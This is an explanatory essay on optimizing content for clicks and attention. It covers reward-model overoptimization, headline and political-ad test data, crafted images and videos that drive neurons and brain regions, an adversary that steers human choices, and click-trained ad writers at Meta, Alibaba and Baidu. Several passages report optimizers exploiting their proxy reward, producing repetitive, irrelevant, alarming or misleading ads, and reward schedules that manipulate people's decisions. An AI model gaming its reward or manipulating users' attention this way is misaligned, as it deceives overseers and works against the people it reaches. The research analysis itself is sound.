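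with α and β fitted to each proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak comes at about 43 samples, and by about 180,000 samples the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning, which trains the generator itself toward high scores, needed more divergence for the same gain but also ran into overoptimization. A penalty for moving away from the original model raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

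A platform can reduce the problem by retraining the predictor on live results, including those for the odd items its search found. It can also score each item with several predictors, so that an error in one is less likely to determine which item is chosen. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports using several predictors.

Overoptimization gives viewers some accidental protection, because a generator that exploits its predictor's errors makes content that people don't click on. The platform will see that failure in live data and has a strong incentive to fix it. But if a search optimizes too hard for actual clicks, at the expense of what viewers would endorse, the platform won't see the problem in click data.

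### How much headlines differ

The best public record of headline tests comes from Upworthy, which tested every article it published. *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) contains the results from January 2013 to April 2015, with 538 million impressions and 8.2 million clicks. For each article, staff wrote several "packages" of a headline and an image, and the site showed visitors one at random. Editors stopped the test when they felt they had enough data, and usually published the winner. If they didn't like the results, they could change the packages and test again, which was a slow form of directed search.

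According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the archive* page, faulty randomization may have affected 22% of the tests, all between June 2013 and January 2014. The archive's team checked with the researchers behind six earlier studies and found no material effect on the studies' findings.

Tests averaged 4.64 packages, and each package averaged 3,569 impressions and 54 clicks. That is a click-through rate of about 1.5%, with a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points per package, so many of the editors' choices must have been close to guesses.

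In *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, Coey and Hung (2022) estimated how much packages truly differed by comparing two from each of 4,677 tests, using only packages with at least 1,000 impressions and 100 clicks. The true differences had a spread about 1.3 times the standard error of a measured difference. Converting that into CTR requires guessing how many clicks the packages got. If most got between 100 and 200, which seems likely given the low average, the spread among individual packages was about 9–13% of their CTR. At a CTR of 1.5%, that is 0.14–0.20 points, so the 0.25 points in the worked example was a little high.

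With perfect measurement, testing 50 packages instead of 5 would raise the winner's CTR by 0.15–0.22 percentage points. An increase in the middle of that range would take it from about 1.70% to 1.88%, or 11% more clicks. Upworthy could have used a better way of judging headlines, but without one, testing more of them would not have helped. If it had split its usual test traffic among 50 packages, the gain over an average package would have fallen from about 0.13 points to 0.10.

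The bell curve may understate what a larger search could find. Coey and Hung found that it fitted the Upworthy data poorly, because large differences were more common than it predicts. The average variation could also have been improved. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed about 105,000 of the variations and found that negative words attracted clicks, although the writers used positive words slightly more often. A generator trained on such data could learn to use negative words every time, which would raise clicks but might not please readers.

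### How much political ads differ

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Each week they randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad, then asked them how they would vote. On average, an ad moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, and the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was 2 points.

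*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) used much more data, from 617 ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested on over 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. It included every eligible experiment from the testing company Swayable, so campaigns couldn't leave out their failures. Both studies separated true differences between ads from sampling noise, and their estimates show how much a tenfold larger search would gain if campaigns could measure each ad perfectly. All figures are in percentage points.

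| Ads | Average effect | Spread of true effects | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Added by the larger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 presidential (Coppock and colleagues) | 0.7 | 2 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| 2018 (Hewitt and colleagues) | 2.3 | 1.42 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency (Hewitt and colleagues) | 1.2 | 0.47 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 2020 presidential (Hewitt and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

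The two presidential rows differ by a factor of six. The smaller figure deserves more weight because it comes from the 2020 tests, which had over 300,000 people. The 2016 experiments usually had 1,000 people a week, split among several groups, and Coppock and colleagues couldn't rule out that all the ads worked equally well. The top result from 2016 also probably overstated the ad's effect. The largest measured effect was 0.43 points on a five-point scale of how favorably people saw a candidate, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*. Given an average effect of 0.05 and an estimated true spread of 0.07, the best of 59 results should have had a true effect of only about 0.2.

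A predictor might be hard to build for political ads. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as tone, messenger and emotional appeal predicted an ad's effect, and hardly any did so consistently across elections. A model might detect features that their coders didn't record, but one trained on the last election could easily mispredict ads' effects in the next.

Campaigns can still win many more votes by testing a handful of ads. Hewitt and colleagues simulated campaigns that pay $15,000 to make each ad and $2.50 for each test respondent, assuming that untested advertising wins one vote per $200. The best plan spent 10–13% of the media budget on making and testing ads. With that plan, a $5 million campaign won about 15,000 more votes than the 25,000 it would have won without testing. The simulation assumes that differences between ads measured in surveys shrink in proportion when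 the ads run in the real world, which no one has properly tested.

Generating ads would remove most of the $15,000 cost of making each one. Suppose a campaign has $120,000 for making and testing ads, true effects are spread as in the 2020 presidential race, and individual answers vary by 25 points on a 100-point scale. At $15,000 per ad, the campaign can test five ads on 3,600 people each, and the winner moves vote choice by about 1.10 points. If ads cost nothing to make, the best plan is to test about twelve on 4,000 people each, and the winner moves vote choice by about 1.21 points, which makes it about 10% more persuasive. Testing a hundred ads would do worse than testing twelve, because the campaign still has to pay respondents and could test each ad on far fewer of them.

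## Do crafted stimuli beat the best natural ones?

Directed search can produce content outside the range that writers and models usually produce, but headline and ad tests give little idea of how much this helps. Vision science allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can design an image for a specific artificial neuron or brain region, then compare its effect with that of the best photographs in a huge collection.

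### Crafted and natural adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that makes a system go wrong, such as an image that a neural network mislabels. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to craft one. The process starts with a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, for example as an elephant. An algorithm calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the probability of another label, such as "clock", and shifts the pixels to make that label more probable. It repeats this many times, keeping each color value within a set limit ε of the original on a scale of 0 to 255. The classifier then labels the image a clock with high confidence, while people still see an elephant, perhaps with a little noise. The same image often fools other classifiers, including some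 trained on different data.

Researchers can also find adversarial inputs without making anything. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "natural adversarial examples" for ordinary, unaltered photographs that a classifier gets wrong. One can collect them by running the classifier over many photographs and keeping the ones it misclassifies.

Filtering photographs resembles what a recommender does with existing posts, and crafting an image resembles what a generator does when viewers' responses steer it. But the analogy fails in several ways. A classifier makes an error when it mislabels a photograph of an elephant, but a strong response to a video isn't an error in itself, because there is no correct amount of attention to give it. An attacker can query a classifier millions of times and get the same answer to the same image, while viewers' responses change as they get tired, get bored or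 recognize the trick. Crafted adversarial images also stay close to an existing photograph, a constraint that generated videos don't have.

The natural stimuli also differ, because creators make videos to hold attention, while nobody took the photographs in a research collection to excite a particular neuron. A generator that beats the best photograph has therefore met a lower standard than one that beats the best TikTok videos.

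### An image for a goldfish detector

In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) found that crafted images beat the best natural ones by a wide margin in artificial neural networks. Their method was meant for living neurons, but they tested it on artificial units because these can be shown far more images than an animal can. Each unit responds to an image with a number, called its activation. One unit had learned to detect goldfish.

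| Images | Number tried | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 10,000 | 30.67 |
| The whole collection of photographs | About 1.4 million | 40.55 |
| Images evolved for this unit | 10,000 | 72.42 |

The method needs an image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The search began with 20 random codes, whose pictures looked like noise. A genetic algorithm scored each code by how strongly its picture activated the unit, then bred 20 new codes, favoring parents with high scores. This ran for 500 generations, although the activation leveled off after about 300. The algorithm had no information about the inside of the network and calculated no gradients.

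For the goldfish unit, trying 143 times as many photographs raised the best activation by 32%, and the evolved image's activation was 79% higher than that new best. Across many units, Xiao and Kreiman found that the best activation grew almost logarithmically with the number of photographs sampled, so each tenfold increase added a roughly constant amount, about 4.6 for the goldfish unit. If that trend continued, matching the evolved image's activation of 72.42 would take about 13 trillion photographs. This is a long extrapolation from two points, but it shows how different directed search can be from the best-of-N sampling behind the headline estimates.

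The result extended beyond the goldfish unit. Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of four layers of this network, and did the same in five larger networks. The evolved images typically beat the best photograph in the collection, except in the early layers of two networks. The method also worked when the generator was trained on photographs of objects and the target network on photographs of places. Starting from a unit's 20 best photographs instead of noise helped only in the higher layers, and starting from mediocre photographs didn't help.

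### Noise and living neurons

The goldfish unit gives the same reading every time it receives the same image. To imitate a living neuron, Xiao and Kreiman added random variation, so a good image produced about 20 spikes on average but sometimes 15 or 25. The evolved images still beat 10,000 random photographs in four of the five layers tested. In the fifth, the goldfish unit's own layer, the advantage was no longer statistically reliable (p = 0.19).

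Clicks are similarly noisy. At a click-through rate of 1.5%, testing 10,000 headlines until each had about 20 clicks would take roughly 13 million impressions, more than any one viewer could supply.

Noise also changed which search method worked best. One alternative to the genetic algorithm estimates a gradient by making small changes to a code and measuring their effects. It beat the genetic algorithm in the network's two highest layers when there was no noise, but lost in every layer tested when noise was added. It also often failed to find good images under noise, because random variation hides the effect of a small change. Estimating gradients directly from viewers' responses would be difficult for the same reason.

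Living neurons also differ from artificial units in how they respond to textures and objects. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used the responses of neurons in macaque monkeys to guide two image generators at once. One generator makes texture-like patterns and comes from the same family as the one in XDream, and the other makes realistic objects. Artificial units responded more strongly to the optimized textures than to the optimized objects at every layer, even the layer that classifies objects. Neurons in the monkeys' early and middle visual areas also responded more strongly to textures, but those in a higher area responded equally to both. In that area, about four in ten searches with either generator failed to raise a neuron's firing rate significantly. Part of the goldfish result may therefore come from a bias toward texture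 in artificial networks that is absent in higher visual areas of the brain.

### Images for the human brain

Researchers can't usually record single neurons in people, so they use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across whole regions of the brain. Scanning is too slow and expensive for 10,000 rounds of trial and error, so Gu, Jamison and colleagues searched with a predictive model instead (*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, 2023). They averaged models that predicted how each of eight people's brains would respond to an image. With this average model, they ranked 72,000 photographs, took the 40 with the highest predicted response in a target region, and generated 40 synthetic images for the same region. Then they showed both sets to six new people in a scanner.

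Photographs and synthetic images predicted to have a strong effect did produce stronger responses in the target regions than images of the same kind predicted to have an average effect. But the synthetic images had no general advantage over the top photographs:

| Region | Target of the images? | Stronger response to |
|---|---|---|
| Fusiform face area 1 | Yes | No significant difference |
| Extrastriate body area | Yes | No significant difference |
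| Visual word form area 1 | Yes | Photographs |
| Anterior temporal face area | No | Synthetic images |
| Fusiform body area 1 | No | Synthetic images |
| Medial temporal face area | No | Photographs |
| Visual word form area 2 | No | Photographs |

With only six participants, the study could have missed a modest difference in the face or body area. The generated images lost in the word area because the generator couldn't produce legible text. It made speedometers, bottles and watches with unreadable markings, while the best photographs showed things like road signs. Image models have since become much better at legible text, so a repeat of the experiment might not find the same gap.

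In a second session, Gu and colleagues used a separate model for each participant to choose and generate images for the fusiform face area. Personalized synthetic images did no better there than synthetic images made for the group, but they did better in the medial temporal face area. Personalized photographs brought no improvement in any of the five face regions. Gu and colleagues suggest that repeatedly adjusting a synthetic image can fit it to one person more closely than choosing from a fixed set of photographs can.

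*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used a newer generator and a different search. The method represents a photograph as a list of numbers taken from a model that links images and text, then adjusts those numbers by following the gradient of the predicted brain response. A diffusion model turns the result into an image. For most of the people and visual regions studied, a second brain model that played no part in the search predicted higher responses to the generated images than to the top photographs.

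They tested real responses in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Starting from 65 photographs with a predicted response near zero, they generated 65 images to raise the response and 65 to lower it. Six new people saw these in a scanner, along with the neutral originals and the 65 photographs with the highest and lowest predictions out of 72,000. The images designed to raise the response were mostly faces with strong expressions. They produced clearly stronger responses than the neutral photographs but did not outperform the top photographs, which also featured emotional faces (p = 0.870). The images designed to lower the response didn't differ significantly from the neutral ones, although the photographs with the lowest predictions did.

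Matching the top photographs is still an achievement, because the method started with pictures that had no particular effect and brought them level with the top 0.1% of a large collection. That would help an advertiser with a few mediocre product photos far more than a video app with an enormous stock of videos.

### Evolving a video through its prompts

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to video, which is closer to what a feed shows. It treats a prompt as a string of genes. Each gene is one choice from a category such as lighting, facial expression or the relationship between two people. The still image has 614 options in 30 categories, and the motion has 163 options in 11. A generator turns each prompt into an image, and a model trained on brain scans predicts the response in a target brain region. The algorithm uses the best 30% of the prompts as parents, mixing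 their genes and occasionally changing them at random. After 400 images, it takes the best one and tries 200 ways to animate it for two seconds. The whole search takes about 100 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

Tang and colleagues compared their generated videos with Moments in Time, a collection of short real videos, and report that theirs reached "the top 99.8%" of its responses on average. This doesn't show that the generated videos beat the best natural ones. The figure is probably a percentile, since the researchers describe a failed method's score of 24.0% the same way and say it fell below the average natural video. About 0.2% of the real videos would then have done better, or some 1,400 clips if the comparison covered all 715,334 usable ones. If the figure is instead a share of the highest natural response, the generated videos still fell slightly short of the best real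 clip on average.

All of these scores are predictions, and the model that guided the search also scored the results. A video that exploited an error in the model would therefore do well in both the search and the scoring. NeuroVolve's second brain model gives some protection against this, and Tang and colleagues say that their videos need testing in a scanner.

BrainDiVE, the method that scored 24.0%, uses gradients from a brain model to steer a generator. With video it produced visual glitches, and none of the samples showed what the target region is known to prefer. Prompt search did better in every comparison. This favors Karpathy's weaker claim, that revising prompts may be enough, over his suggestion of following gradients through the video model. But the result covers only one gradient method in one setup, and NeuroVolve's gradients worked well enough on still images. Evolving the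 prompts beat picking them at random, but only by about half a standard deviation.

### Can crafted images change what people see?

A stronger response in a brain region doesn't necessarily change what a person sees or does. Adversarial images can test perception, but early results conflicted. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could often anticipate how a machine would label an image crafted to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) argued that the agreement between people and machines was weak and came largely from educated guesses based on superficial features such as color. Agreement dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers.

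Veerabadran and colleagues designed an experiment in which such guesses wouldn't help. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelet, and could look at them for as long as they liked. A faint change pushed classifiers toward "cat" in one copy and toward "truck" in the other. In some blocks of trials, participants had to choose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. Both copies obviously showed an omelet, so only the faint changes could favor one answer.

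With the smallest change, which moved no color value by more than 2 out of 255, people made the intended choice on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network not used in crafting the images made that choice 85.3% of the time. Across all four sizes of change, the average effect on people was 5 to 7 percentage points. But when asked what a single altered image showed, people made few mistakes even with the largest change.

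The effect is real but tiny, and we don't know whether it extends to anything commercially useful. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone might be able to make a politician's photograph look slightly more trustworthy, but they didn't test this. They also note that a weak effect on each person could still matter across a population.

### An adversary for human choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, produced a much larger effect by controlling rewards instead of pixels. Their participants repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face as a reward or a sad face if there was none. An adversary secretly decided in advance which squares would give a reward on each trial. Its goal was to make people choose one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it couldn't simply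 assign more to the target.

To build the adversary, they first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. A second program then learned by trial and error to steer the network's choices toward the target. It trained on the network because it needed far more practice than human volunteers could provide.

The adversary got 157 new people to choose the target square on 70% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the simulated person. It worked by timing the rewards. It tended to assign them to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one. Each square received 25 rewards, but people saw many fewer of the other square's rewards than of the target's. A later analysis, *Attractor Inversion* (2026), found that in this task the adversary significantly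 changed only the part of the modeled decision process that deals with unrewarded choices.

Dezfouli and colleagues found that their method also worked in a test of self-control and in a game where two players exchange money. In the money game, they trained one adversary to produce a fair outcome, so the technique can also serve benign goals. All of these adversaries controlled only what happened and when, without generating any content, as a recommender does when it decides which existing post comes next.

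### Why none of this is attention in a feed

In the scans by Gu and colleagues, participants had to keep their eyes on a central dot and press a button when an image repeated. Each image stayed up for two seconds, regardless of whether they liked it. A road sign can activate a word area without making anyone want to keep looking at it. The amygdala responds to emotional faces, but so far the generated faces have only matched photographs of the same kind, and advertisers have long used smiling faces.

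The omelet experiment told people what to look for and required them to answer, and the reward task let participants choose only between two squares. Someone scrolling through a feed can watch the next video, open another app or go to bed. The videos also have sound, plots and familiar people, and their effect depends on what the viewer has already seen that evening. An image that exaggerates one feature may hold a viewer's attention the first time but look like spam by the tenth.

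These measurements help show when an optimizer can find an artificial stimulus that works better than the best natural one. Like click counts, though, they can't distinguish an attention exploit from something people are glad to see.

### The model of the viewer is the bottleneck

Generated stimuli beat natural ones by the widest margin when the search could measure its actual target 10,000 times without noise. The searches aimed at the human brain had to rely on predicted responses, and in the scanner their images did about as well as the best photographs. The generators and targets also differed, so prediction error can't explain the whole gap. But Gu and colleagues found that the more accurately their model predicted a participant's responses, the more the images chosen or made to excite a region outperformed the average ones, which is direct evidence that prediction error matters.

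The two experiments on behavior suggest that a model of people is a much better guide to people than a model of photographs. The choice adversary moved its simulated person 26 points above an even split and real people 20 points, so about three quarters of the effect carried over. In the omelet experiment, the smallest change moved a neural network 35 points and people 2 points, or about 6% as much. The simulated person was trained on data from hundreds of people doing the same task, while the image classifiers were trained to label photographs, with no data on how people respond to faint changes. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

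Prediction errors affect selection too, since Gu and colleagues also used their model to choose the photographs, but a generator can stray further from the images that the model learned from. Measure every score from the average photograph. Suppose the model gives the crafted image k times the score of the best photograph, and that a share a of a photograph's predicted score turns out to be real, compared with a share b of the crafted image's. The crafted image does better only if

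k × b > a.

Suppose the model's predicted score for the crafted image is 1.8 times its score for the photograph (k = 1.8), and half of the photograph's predicted score is real. The crafted image then needs at least 28% of its predicted score to be real to beat the photograph. If only 25% is real, it loses.

A designer can keep b high by staying close to familiar images, but this also limits k. Partly for this reason, Gu and colleagues set their generator to favor realism over variety, and their model was about as accurate on the synthetic images as on the photographs. The synthetic images were about as effective as the photographs in two of the three target regions. A generator that strayed further from familiar images could reach higher predicted scores, but more of its success might be an artifact of the model.

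Platforms have a great advantage over brain researchers here because they have records of what millions of people watched, skipped and bought. Those records measure the behavior platforms want to change, rather than a stand-in such as blood oxygen. Their models should therefore predict responses to familiar kinds of video fairly well. Like the brain models, though, they have to extrapolate for a video unlike any in the records, until the platform retrains them on responses to such videos. Gu and colleagues likewise expect their models to improve most with more recordings of people looking at synthetic images.

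## How is a model trained to write for clicks?

Meta has click records for millions of ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used these records to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites ads to win more clicks. The paper calls this method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. AI companies often train chatbots on the judgments of hired raters, but this method uses the behavior of Facebook users, who don't know that clicking on an ad or scrolling past it serves as a rating.

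AdLlama suggests ad text in Meta's software for advertisers. If a bookshop owner types an invitation to come in at the weekend, for example, the model writes variations of it. The owner can edit the suggestions or ignore them, and can run up to five texts with one ad. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing texts more often.

### From old ads to a reward model

An ad's CTR depends on its picture, audience and product, so comparing the texts of unrelated ads would reveal little. Meta already had a tool that let advertisers enter several of their own texts for one ad and keep everything else the same. Jiang and colleagues took English texts with at least 2,000 impressions each, paired texts from the same ad, and marked the one with the higher CTR as preferred, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

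They attribute the difference in CTR within a pair to the text. That is mostly reasonable, but the tool also adjusted delivery to find the best text. If it showed the two texts to different kinds of people, part of the difference came from the audience.

The next step was to fit a reward model, which gives each text y for an ad x a score r(x, y). The gap between two scores sets the probability that one text beats the other:

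P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of winning, and a lead of 0.28 raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 57%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. Jiang and colleagues also tried predicting each text's CTR directly, but that model was worse at ranking similar texts.

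The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs left out of training, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the recorded winners won by luck, which limits how well any model can score. If two texts have true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3% and each gets 2,000 impressions, the worse text will come out ahead about 36% of the time, so even a perfect predictor would score only 64% on such pairs. Many texts had more impressions than that, which raises the best achievable score.

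If CTRs follow a bell curve, 57% accuracy means the scores have a correlation of about 0.22 with the measured CTRs and a higher correlation with the true CTRs. Picking the top-scoring text out of 1,000 would then raise the CTR by at least 0.7 standard deviations on average. That is more than an advertiser would gain by knowing the exact CTRs of two texts and running the better one.

### Training the writer

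The writer began as Llama 2 Chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to imitate good ads. Reinforcement learning then changed it to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y).

Here x is the advertiser's original text, y is the variation the model writes, π is the model being trained and π_ref is the starting model.

- The reward r(x, y) is the predicted appeal of the variation.
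- The KL term measures drift from the starting model. A text that has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start adds ln 20, or about 3.
- The length term counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta added it because the model tended to write ads that were too long.

The weights β and α set how heavily training penalizes drift and length. With made-up weights of β = 0.1 and α = 0.005, a variation that scores 1.0, has become 20 times as likely and has 40 tokens gets a total of 1.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.5. Another that scores 1.3 but has become 400 times as likely and has 100 tokens gets only 1.3 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.2. Training would favor the first, although the reward model scores the second higher.

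In each training step, the model writes variations, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization makes the better ones slightly more likely and the worse ones slightly less likely. Like Kuaishou's training method, this algorithm doesn't need a gradient through the content.

The penalties didn't fully prevent overoptimization. After a certain number of steps, the reward kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose which version of the model to release by scoring the saved versions with a second reward model, trained on different data, and having people compare a small number of ads.

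### What the Facebook test measured

From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the model that only imitated good ads. After statistical adjustments, CTR was about 3.3% in the AdLlama group and 3.1% in the other group, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The evidence is weaker on how much AdLlama helped, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, and the unadjusted CTRs of 3.44% and 3.04% differ by 13%.

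The imitation model learned from ads that contractors and a larger language model had rewritten to follow instructions such as making the text clearer or turning it into a question. Everyone in the test had access to an AI tool, so the 6.7% measures what reinforcement learning added to an AI writer and doesn't show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

Advertisers also chose which texts ran. If the reward model overrated a silly text, the advertiser could drop it before any reader saw it. But the CTR covered all the ads that an advertiser created to get a direct response, including any that used none of the suggestions. This probably hides part of the effect of the suggested texts that ran.

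Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variants (19.9 each, compared with 16.8) but did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variants also gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, so a little of the CTR gain may come from that larger selection. In the months before the test, these advertisers averaged about three variants per ad. If variants differ about as much as Upworthy's headlines did, 18.5% more of them would raise the CTR by about 1% at most.

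### Learning from its own ads

AdLlama learned in a single round from ads that people had already written, and it never received feedback on its own texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeatedly running the model's ads, adding the results to the data and training again. This would correct the reward model's errors and let AdLlama try styles that no advertiser had used.

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren et al., 2025) describes how the Chinese retailer Alibaba completed one turn of this cycle with product titles on its shopping platform. At first, a 7-billion-parameter model with a simple prompt wrote titles that got 9.83% fewer clicks per impression than the human-written ones. Generating more titles for each product didn't solve the problem, because the extra titles were repetitive and the share that beat the human title fell from 41%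 to 26%.

The team therefore had a model imitate the style of five successful titles for similar products. The team then ran a million of these titles for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic and paired each winning title with the human title it beat. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser, using the starting model as the reference. It doesn't need a separate reward model.

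Noise was a serious problem. A model trained on products with at most 100 page views ranked 52.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500. To address this, the team showed the same titles to a second, identical group of users. A pair got full weight if the same title won in both groups and half weight if it didn't, and larger wins got more weight.

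The trained model wrote one title for each of a million new products, and these titles had a CTR 4.76% higher than the human-written ones. Without the weighting, the gain was 3.48%. Many of the human titles were strings of keywords, so they weren't hard to improve on. The gain fell to 1.11% when Alibaba used the method across all its traffic, possibly because a lively title stands out less when the titles around it are lively too.

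Before training on clicks, the model's titles had done slightly worse than the human ones, so one round of feedback raised the average title's CTR by about 5% in the test. A publisher would gain roughly as much by knowing the exact CTRs of two Upworthy headlines and running the better one, but would have to test every new pair. The trained model writes better titles for products it has never seen. Alibaba gathered feedback on a million titles in two weeks, about as long as a single YouTube thumbnail test can take. It could repeat the cycle, although later rounds may well gain less.

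### Searching for images

Daviet and Nishimura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, used nine rounds of live feedback from Instagram to search for landscape pictures to advertise an outdoor-activities company. According to their *Online Appendix* (2026), each picture is described by a code of 304 numbers, 48 for the layout and 256 for the style. One neural network predicts a picture's CTR from its code, and another predicts whether the company's managers would accept it. In each round, the software followed gradients through these networks to find the pictures whose results would be most useful for locating the best ones.

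This comes closer to Karpathy's proposal than AdLlama does, although the gradient adjusts only the picture's code and the image generator stays the same.

The search produced images with a mean CTR of 0.98%, according to *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. A professional designer's images averaged 0.65%, and images that another AI model had optimized for looks averaged 0.78%. The lead over the designer was about 50%, but this was one designer working for one company. In a test 18 months later, without retraining, the system's images led the company's current human-designed campaign by only 4%, with a CTR of 3.38% compared with 3.24%.

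The images optimized for looks also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points compared with 0.26 for the system's images. If each set had ten images and CTRs followed a bell curve, the best image in each set would have a CTR of about 1.4%. A company that tests ten images and keeps the winner might therefore gain little from the nine rounds of training. The system helps most when a company wants to run the whole set.

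The managers' approval also limited the search. The appendix shows little overlap between the pictures with the highest predicted CTRs and those that managers were most likely to accept.

JD.com, another Chinese retailer, faced a similar conflict. In *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe backgrounds for product photographs. The model writes two descriptions, an image generator draws both, and a reward model predicts which picture will get more clicks. Much like Meta's, the reward model was trained on pairs of ads for the same product. The researchers warn that training on this reward alone can put a sports background that sells running shoes behind a jar of face cream, which misleads shoppers, so they added training pairs that tie the background to the product.

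### Writing for the search engine

A system can also win clicks by getting an ad shown more often. In *Applying Large Language Models to Sponsored Search Advertising*, Reisenbichler, Reutterer and Schweidel (2026) built such a system for the ads that appear above search results. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on search ads. For each search phrase, they made the model more likely to use words from the top ten ordinary results and from the page the ad links to. Software scored the ads on how well they matched those pages and how many keywords they contained. A specialist then made small edits to the top-scoring ad.

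The team built the score from earlier research on search ads, not by training on clicks, and checked that ads with higher scores tended to appear in higher positions. They then ran the ads for a business school and an IT company. The competing ads came from trained study participants, who wrote one for each search phrase, and from the organizations' own specialists, who used a smaller set of general ads.

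| Campaign | Ads | Impressions | Clicks | CTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | AI system | 21,252 | 2,002 | 9.4% |
| Business school | Study participants | 17,374 | 1,802 | 10.4% |
| Business school | Specialists' usual ads | 9,741 | 1,330 | 13.7% |
| IT company | AI system | 34,590 | 1,507 | 4.4% |
| IT company | Study participants | 12,031 | 530 | 4.4% |
| IT company | Specialists' usual ads | 1,255 | 7 | 0.6% |

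The AI system got the most clicks in both campaigns, but its click-through rate was the lowest of the three for the business school and no better than the participants' for the IT company. It got more clicks than the participants because Google showed the system's ads more often. The click-through rates aren't directly comparable, because Google's software decided which searches each ad appeared on. Still, they don't suggest that readers found the AI system's ads more appealing.

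More optimization didn't always help. In a test by Reisenbichler and colleagues, the AI system's ads got 366 clicks when they led to pages that another AI tool had optimized for search engines, compared with 615 when they led to the original human-written pages.

### When clicks are the wrong target

Most advertisers want a conversion, such as a purchase or a sign-up, and use clicks as a proxy. Meta trained on clicks because conversions are rarer and therefore noisier. In a later test in the sponsored-search study, one set of ads for the business school got more clicks but fewer conversions than another, so training on clicks alone would have favored the wrong set. Ads that GPT-4 wrote from a detailed prompt got 2,192 clicks and 7 conversions, while ads that Google's Gemini wrote from a basic prompt got 1,255 clicks and 19 conversions.

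*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the search company Baidu that trains on predicted conversions per impression instead. The model writes five ads for each search, and training favors those that score above the group's average. Besides predicted conversions, the score rewards suitable length and format, relevance, factual correctness and variety, and it penalizes misleading or exaggerated claims. In live use, the system raised conversions per impression by 9.19% over an older ad-writing model. A newer model that had only learned to imitate good ads raised them by 5.25% over the same baseline, so the system beat it by about 3.7%.

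The extra rewards matter because training on predicted conversions alone damaged the ads. Wang and colleagues added the rewards one at a time and measured the results after 150 training steps:

| Rewards | Predicted conversions per impression | Variety | Relevance, correctness and low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Plus predicted conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
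| Plus variety | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Plus relevance, correctness and low risk | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Full system, with some penalties applied to specific words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but the ads became repetitive, less relevant and less reliable. The full system lost more than half of those predicted conversions. Some of the lost conversions were probably never real, because the writing model was trained against the same model that made the predictions. Others may have depended on claims that Baidu wouldn't allow.

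Even a real conversion doesn't show that an ad served the reader well. One of RELATE's published ads, for people searching for ways to correct short-sightedness, reads "Stay Alert to Childhood Myopia! Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction". A parent might respond because the information is useful or because the ad is alarming, and either response would count as a conversion. The older model's ad also told mothers to take the problem seriously, so the alarm didn't start with RELATE.

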